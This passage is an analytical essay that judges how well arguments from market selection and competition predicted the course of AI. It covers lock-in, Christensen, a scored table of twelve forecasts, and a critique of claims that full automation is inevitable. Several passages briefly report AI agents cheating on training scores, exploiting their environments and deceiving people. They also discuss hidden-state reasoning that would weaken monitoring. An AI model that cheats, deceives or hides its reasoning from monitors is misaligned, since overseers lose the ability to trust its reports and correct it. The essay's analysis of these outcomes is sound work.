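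Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains how this can happen even if every user chooses sensibly. In one of his examples, each of two technologies becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The table shows what each is worth to the next user.

| Previous adopters of the technology | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
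| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first user chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A more attractive to the second user, and everyone after that chooses A as well. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34 if people had adopted it instead. In another version of the model, users have different tastes and arrive in random order, so chance decides which technology gets far enough ahead to win.

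Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that the keyboard is a bad example. They pointed out that Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study and the Navy's comparison had serious flaws. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. QWERTY typists who received further training then improved more than the Dvorak typists did. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited by retraining its own staff without waiting for other offices to change.

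They also argued that the owner of a better technology has a reason to break the lock-in. With Arthur's numbers, B's owner could attract the first 20 users by paying them a total of 63, which covers the difference between B's value and 10, the value of A when nobody has adopted it. By then B is as good as A, and the owner could recover the 63 by charging the next 20 or so users the amount by which B's value exceeds 10. This requires an owner who can afford the early losses and charge later users, so it wouldn't work for a design that anybody may copy.

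Liebowitz and Margolis weakened David's example much more than Arthur's model. Lock-in remains possible, but someone who claims it has happened needs to show that the losing design was better by enough to cover the cost of switching. The survival of an old design isn't enough evidence, since the design may have survived because it is good.

### Christensen and the iPhone

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor known for his theory of disruptive innovation, made a prominent forecast of this kind in 2007. In his theory, established firms usually win contests to build a better version of their existing product, because they have the money and motivation to respond. Newcomers do better when they start with a cheap or simple product that the leaders don't want to sell. In a *BusinessWeek* interview that June, shortly before the iPhone went on sale, Christensen said that, according to his theory,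 it would not succeed, because it was a better phone and companies such as Nokia had every reason to beat it.

Another part of his theory counted against Apple, which designs the iPhone's hardware and operating system together. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), he and Michael Raynor had argued that such integrated products win until products are good enough for their users. Modular products then take over, because specialised suppliers can make the parts more cheaply and improve them separately.

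By July 2016 Apple had sold a billion iPhones, and Nokia had sold its phone business to Microsoft. Christensen later said that he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product. He had seen it as a better phone, but it was also a simpler, more portable rival to the laptop. This explanation reconciles the theory with the iPhone's success, but anyone using the theory in 2007 first had to decide which market the iPhone belonged to, and the answer wasn't obvious until people had used it.

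The technology analyst Ben Thompson offered a different explanation in *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* (2013). Many of Christensen's cases involved business customers, who compare prices and measurable features and often buy for other people to use. Consumers who choose their own phone may keep paying for ease of use long after the hardware is good enough. If so, Christensen had the wrong selection criterion.

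The argument for modular products was partly right. Most of the world's smartphones have long run Google's Android, which many manufacturers combine with parts from different suppliers. Apple has sold far fewer phones but has earned much of the industry's profit. Both designs survived competition because some buyers wanted a cheaper phone and others would pay more for an integrated one.

### When selection is fast and picks the efficient design

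Taken together, the theory and the evidence suggest that competition works quickly and favours the efficient design when:

1. Firms try the efficient design early, before a worse one has gained a large lead.
2. Firms that succeed with it keep using it, and their rivals can see what to copy.
3. It earns more because it is efficient, and other advantages such as location or reputation don't outweigh this.
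4. It remains more profitable as it spreads and prices change.
5. Firms that use it can expand, with their own profits or with money from investors who judge them accurately.
6. Customers can switch cheaply, and the design is useful to them even if few others have adopted it.
7. Technology and demand change slowly enough for the design to spread before something else becomes better.

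## When market-selection reasoning holds and when it misleads

The conditions for efficient selection are hard to check in advance, and few people who made predictions about AI tried to check them. By December 2026, the predictions had fared as follows.

| Prediction | Direction | Timing | Cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will replace tools (Gwern) | Right | No date; took at least seven years | Demand for finished work, sped up by competition | Programming first, least where errors do great harm |
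| Agents will be more intelligent than tools (Gwern) | Partly right | No date | Training scores more than customers | Subjects where a computer can check answers |
| Specialised systems will do the work (Drexler) | Wrong for models, partly right for products | No date | Training costs for models, running costs for products | Specialists survive in unusual or very frequent tasks |
| AI designs will converge (Hanson) | Right | No date | Laboratories copied what trained well | Designs, but not trained parts |
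| AI workers will be humanlike (Hanson) | Right by analogy | No date | Training on human text | Mainly systems that people talk to |
| AI workers will be docile (Caplan) | Right by analogy | No date | Developers wanted obedient assistants | Most instructions, but not all |
| Customers will refuse unsafe AI (Pinker, LeCun, Hanson) | Right only for faults that buyers notice | No date | Users' complaints | Fails for hidden or enjoyable faults |
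| Rivals will cut safety (Armstrong and colleagues) | Unresolved | No date | No clear effect of competition so far | Hidden faults persist |
| AI will become selfish (Hendrycks) | Wrong so far | No date | Misconduct came from training | Very hard tasks with automatic scoring |
| Open models will win (Sernau) | Wrong on quality and spending, right on price | No date | Firms that were behind gave models away | Cheap, plentiful work |
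| Only a few firms will matter (Barnett) | Mostly right on spending | No date | High fixed costs | Spending, but not tokens |
| Reasoning will move into hidden states (*AI 2027*) | Not yet | March 2027, still to come | Too early to say | Small research models |

Five of the twelve predictions were right or mostly right about direction, though two of those hold only by analogy, because they are about brain emulations, which nobody has built. Another four were right about part of what they covered. Only *AI 2027* gave a date. Of the first five, only Barnett's seems to have come true mainly because of competition. The others would probably have come true with much less competition, since customers wanted finished work, transformers trained well, and developers had their own reasons to train obedient assistants on human text.

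There are several possible explanations for the misses, and none of them fits every case.

### Designs that nobody had compared

Drexler, Hanson, Caplan and Sernau all reasoned about choices that developers never faced in the form they described. Drexler compared narrow systems with a general agent that looked very hard to build. A month later, GPT-2 pointed to another option, training one broad model and adapting it. Hanson and Caplan argued about copies of human brains, but language models arrived before any such copies. Sernau expected small open models to beat large closed ones and didn't foresee large open models paid for by Chinese companies.

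This doesn't explain the mistakes about honesty, because everyone already knew that a system could be honest or dishonest. A new design doesn't always ruin a forecast either. Gwern predicted agents years before language models were useful, and Drexler's claim that customers would buy services has held up much better than his claim about specialised networks. Both described what the customer would get, which changes less than the technology that provides it, though forecasts of this kind are also easier to satisfy.

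### What decides which design spreads

Forecasters mostly assumed that the more productive or cheaper design would win. But a chatbot's tone succeeded if people liked it, and OpenAI built their approval directly into its training. Laboratories adopted the transformer because it was easy to train. Sernau thought people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a comparable free one existed, but businesses paid much more for models that were only slightly better.

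Drexler, by contrast, was right about what buyers want but wrong about which design would provide it. Agents cheat because developers trained them to get high scores, and cheating sometimes raised the score. No buyer likes cheating, so a mistake about what buyers want doesn't explain it either.

### Models, products and industries

The same evidence can count for or against a prediction, depending on what the prediction is about. Drexler was wrong about models but partly right about products. Open models lead on some services by tokens used, while closed developers lead by money spent. Even a prediction about a single company may be too broad, since Google's models differed widely in how often they cheated.

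This explanation is easy to abuse, because someone who is wrong about models can always say afterwards that they meant products. That defence is fair only if they said so beforehand. It also doesn't apply to Hendrycks, who was clearly writing about the systems themselves.

### Traits that come together

A trait can spread because it comes with another trait that the market selects for. A model that learns skills from human text also picks up human manners, so Hanson was right about manner, though for a reason he hadn't given. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, wrong answers spread because they tended to be short. Agents that don't give up easily are useful, but they also persist with tasks they should abandon.

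Other traits proved separable. OpenAI can now sell warm and businesslike versions of the same model. In El and Zou's sales experiment, a company could apparently have removed the extra false claims at little cost. Whether two traits appear together therefore depends on how developers train the model and how much it costs to separate them.

### What sets the date

Competition favoured AI agents as much in 2023 as in 2025, but they spread only once training had made them reliable enough. There may also be demand for brain emulations (ems), but nobody has yet managed to build one.

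A second delay begins once the technology works. Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, says automation is slow because companies have built their procedures around people and must redesign those procedures before they can exploit a machine fully. Otherwise they end up with absurdities such as robotic process automation, in which software clicks through screens made for human clerks. Gwern adds that a crisis can overcome this inertia and make companies abruptly adopt technology that has existed for years.

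Technical feasibility explains why many market-selection predictions got the timing wrong, but it explains few of the cases where they got the direction wrong. Businesses still paid for closed models even though good open ones existed within months of Sernau's memo. Agents that deceive people also exist, but they haven't displaced obedient ones.

### Laws and company policies

Law explains surprisingly few of the failed predictions. It has limited where traits spread, for example by requiring pilots in airliners and restricting children's use of companion apps, but it didn't reverse any of the twelve predicted trends. Some policies help a trait spread, such as the Chinese government's encouragement of open releases. OpenAI's models may still reason in text partly because the company wants to monitor them, but slower training is enough to explain this. Most laws aimed at AI are only a year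 or two old, so they may matter more later.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premises

Hanson argued that competition would make AI safer, while Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that it would make AI more dangerous. Sernau and Barnett both reasoned from the cost of building models but disagreed about who would survive. When two conclusions can't both be true, at most half of the pair can be right, however carefully each side argues.

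Each time, the two sides disagreed about a further question of fact, such as whether customers can see a fault or how quickly copying gets cheaper. Their predictions depended mostly on their answers, for which they usually gave less evidence than for the general point about competition. But these disagreements don't prove that market-selection reasoning is worthless. Hanson's and Caplan's views turned out to be compatible, because a worker can be both humanlike and obedient. And Hanson used competition to predict that AI designs would converge, but no one in the 2008 debate used it to argue that they would stay diverse.

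### Did the hits beat a baseline?

Three of the five correct predictions (agents, convergence and humanlike workers) did better than extending the trends of the time. Caplan's and Barnett's did not, because voice assistants were already obedient in 2016, and in 2023 the best models were already closed and came from a few companies.

Two cases are useful to examine because we have other people's forecasts from the time. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better.

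For agents, the rival forecast is Karnofsky's "default picture" of AI as a kind of Google Maps. Neither he nor Gwern gave probabilities, but if Karnofsky had put the chance that agents would become central to a large field of work at 20% and Gwern had put it at 80%, their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.04 once agents had spread through programming (lower is better).

Gwern's lead is smaller against a better baseline, extrapolation from existing trends. The readers who discussed Karnofsky's post in 2012 already knew of trading programs, autopilots and self-driving cars, and someone who extended that trend would also have predicted agents. The economic argument gave less of a lead to anyone who repeated it later, and by March 2025 it added little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls having called agents "the next stage of scaling"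 that month, in an article mostly about existing trends continuing.

Numerical forecasts exist for open models. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison asked on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* of several coming years. The answer for 2025 was yes, but shortly before January 2025 forecasters had put the chance at 15%. They gave 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028, and a related Metaculus question stood at 20%.

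Since open models still trailed closed ones at the time, "frontier" can't have meant the very best model available. Suppose that a reader of Sernau's memo had given 80%, and apply both forecasts to the looser and the stricter meaning:

| What counts as success on January 1, 2025 | Outcome | Crowd, at 15% | Sernau's reader, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model at the frontier, as Metaculus judged it | Yes | 0.72 | 0.04 |
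| An open model better than every closed one | No | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Sernau predicted that open models would overtake closed ones. His reasoning was much less accurate than the crowd's on that question, but more accurate on whether open models would get close.

Hidden-state reasoning also has a baseline. An early forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) gave a 25% chance by September 2026 and 50% by June 2027. Interpolating gives about 45% by the end of April 2027. Only 13 people had contributed, and Metaculus later moved its estimate to December 2027. The question is also about a public release, while the company in *AI 2027* keeps its model in-house. Still, many forecasters won't be very surprised if the prediction comes true on time.

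### How other forecasters have done

Todd's October 2026 review covers a different kind of forecast, about how capable AI would become and how much revenue it would generate. Almost everyone's forecasts were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
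|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
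| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who heard them promise something in six months should have expected it in six to 18. Todd's own mistakes came mainly from uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and from reading test scores on the wrong scale. At a steady pace, scores that rise from 2% to 4% in a given time should later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

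All these forecasters knew which way the numbers would move but misjudged the speed. People who argue from market selection also have to predict the direction, and nearly all of them avoided the question of speed. Todd's review suggests that a missing date matters in both directions. The premise that a design isn't good enough yet may no longer be true a year after someone writes it.

The same thing has happened to assessments of *AI 2027*. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that quantitative progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July it raised that estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress overall at 70–90% of the predicted speed. At that pace, the scenario's shift to hidden-state reasoning would come between about June 2027 and January 2028, somewhat earlier than the February figure implied.

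Forecasters don't always underestimate the speed of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that people had expected faster progress than occurred. So there is no fixed correction to apply to forecasts. Some sceptics who argued from commercial incentives have also predicted badly. In 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu reports in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

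Studies of earlier futurists cover longer periods. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads Kahn and Wiener as having expected 90–95% of it to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, commissioned a study of predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Dan Luu scored well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, plus some forecasters he remembered as good.

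| Forecaster | Share judged correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | About 45% | Albright |
| Isaac Asimov | About half | Karnofsky |
| Robert Heinlein | About 35% | Karnofsky |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Luu |
| Steve Yegge, a software engineer | 50% | Luu |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Luu |

These percentages aren't comparable, because the predictions differ so much in difficulty. Caplan, the economist who expected docile ems, got his perfect score mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions and making very cautious predictions of his own. Scorers also disagree with each other, as when Luu scored Kurzweil at 7% on the same Wikipedia list that an admirer had used to claim 86%.

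Luu's comparison of methods is more useful than the scores. The worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics, to every subject, and did badly whether or not the idea was correct. The better ones knew their subject in detail and learned from their errors. Luu picked the better ones from memory, which biases the comparison. But it fits the AI cases, where details about training costs or error rates helped far more with predictions than the true but general claim that "competition rewards what works". Albright also found that accuracy varied widely by field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers and communication, and two of the four worst were about human hibernation, so AI may be easier to forecast than some other subjects.

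### A small and untidy sample

Twelve predictions are too few to give a reliable hit rate. Even if they were a random sample, five hits out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 68%. The sample isn't random, since people remember and argue about striking predictions and forget dull ones. The predictions aren't independent either. Hanson made or shared three of them, and the surprising success of large language models affected nearly all the rest.

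The predictions are often worded so vaguely that another scorer could reach a different verdict. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts and found mostly obstacles: imprecise claims, no stated confidence, and nothing to compare the results with. Some of the outcomes could also change soon. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter more than tripled in about a year, and a similar change in spending would overturn the verdict on Sernau's prediction.

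Predictions can also affect what they predict. If the warning in *AI 2027* leads developers to avoid hidden-state reasoning, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning worked. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when someone who predicts a technology raises money to build it.

### Questions for a new argument

The misses suggest some questions to ask before trusting the next argument of this kind.

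1. What exactly would spread (a type of model, a product, or a few firms' revenue), and what would have to happen by what date for the prediction to fail?
2. Can developers build both designs, and at what cost? What might they build instead?
3. Who chooses between the designs, what do they judge by, and can they see the trait?
4. Does the trait come with something else that people want, and how hard is it to separate the two?
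5. Would a developer with no rivals build the same thing?
6. What would someone predict who had never heard the argument?
7. Which further fact would turn the same premises into the opposite prediction?

Training selects traits, as customers do. *Incentives and Selection* questions whether training favours deception, though OpenAI's training did reward some agents for exploiting their environment.

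### Is full automation inevitable?

The company Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy. One of its founders, Barnett, is the researcher who predicted that only a few firms would matter. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and his co-founders Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to replace human workers completely "will inevitably be created" because it will be so much more useful than tools that assist them. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop.

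Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and Aztec civilisations both had irrigation, currency and standing armies before they came into contact.

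These examples show that an invention tends to follow quickly once its prerequisites exist. They are weaker evidence of what people then do with it. They also leave out inventions that came long after they were possible, such as the wheeled suitcase, which hardly anyone sold before the 1970s. Whether a known technology matters can depend on local conditions. The Aztecs' neighbours put wheels on small figurines but had no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

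Barnett and colleagues answer two counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and could forgo human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They write that the proper test is a technology with a unique and rapid benefit, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. That example is more mixed than they suggest, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though nobody has abolished them.

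The essay's greatest weakness is that its claim is hard to disprove. It gives no date, and it treats a ban that has lasted a generation as a delay. It also predicts that AI will assist people for the next few years, so today's partial automation can't count against it. A testable version might predict that once AI can do most of an occupation's tasks more cheaply than people, employment in that occupation will fall by at least half within 15 years in every large economy.

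It also compares only two designs, which in its example are giving a human cleaner better equipment and building robots that need no human. But a person could also supervise many robots. Suppose a cleaner takes half an hour and costs $10 per room, while a robot costs $2. A supervisor paid $20 an hour to watch 100 robots, each cleaning two rooms an hour, would add 10 cents per room.

| Method | Cost per room | Human time per room |
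|---|---|---|
| Human cleaner | $10.00 | 30 minutes |
| Supervised robots | $2.10 | 18 seconds |
| Robots alone | $2.00 | None |

Switching to supervised robots saves $7.90 per room, and dismissing the supervisor saves another 10 cents. If the supervisor prevents one $50 breakage in every 500 rooms, the firm gains nothing by dismissing them. So a firm can have a much stronger incentive to automate most of a job than to automate the rest, though cleaners lose 99% of the work either way.

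Some buyers also care who does the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where the audience pays partly for human performers. Customers can see this trait, unlike an agent's hidden cheating, and can refuse to give it up. As people get richer, they could spend more on such things, so the economic growth that Barnett and colleagues expect could support some human jobs.

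The baseline forecast is that machines will keep taking over tasks while most adults keep working, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. Todd found no large effect on employment by October 2026. Forethought cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for when all labour would be automated was soon after 2100. But the forecast in a similar survey for the first solution of a famous mathematical problem was off by 28 years, so the labour estimate deserves little trust.

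The premises also allow a different conclusion. If developers build what pays, then taxes, liability law and public funding can change what they build. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded a rival kind of AI company called Workshop Labs, rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course and argues that people can develop some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and colleagues would reply that a country that used such policies would fall behind. That depends on how large an advantage other countries would gain and how many countries act together, which their essay doesn't estimate.

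A good defence of the essay would give up the word "inevitable" and rely on how easily AI spreads. Gwern's similar prediction about agents beat the baseline of its time because people wanted finished work more than advice. Unlike nuclear power, AI labour has no close substitute. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so if one company or country holds back, others can soon offer something similar. Even a robot workforce that needs a few supervisors would give its owners a large and immediate advantage. To prevent that, most large economies would have to refrain together from using such a workforce for as long as the advantage lasted, whereas restraint on nuclear weapons never required anyone to give up a large part of their income.

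On this reading, a steep fall in human work is a reasonable prediction wherever AI becomes cheaper and buyers don't mind who does the job. The argument doesn't apply to every job or establish when the fall would happen. A delay of 30 years, which Barnett and colleagues treat as a detail, would last most of a working life.
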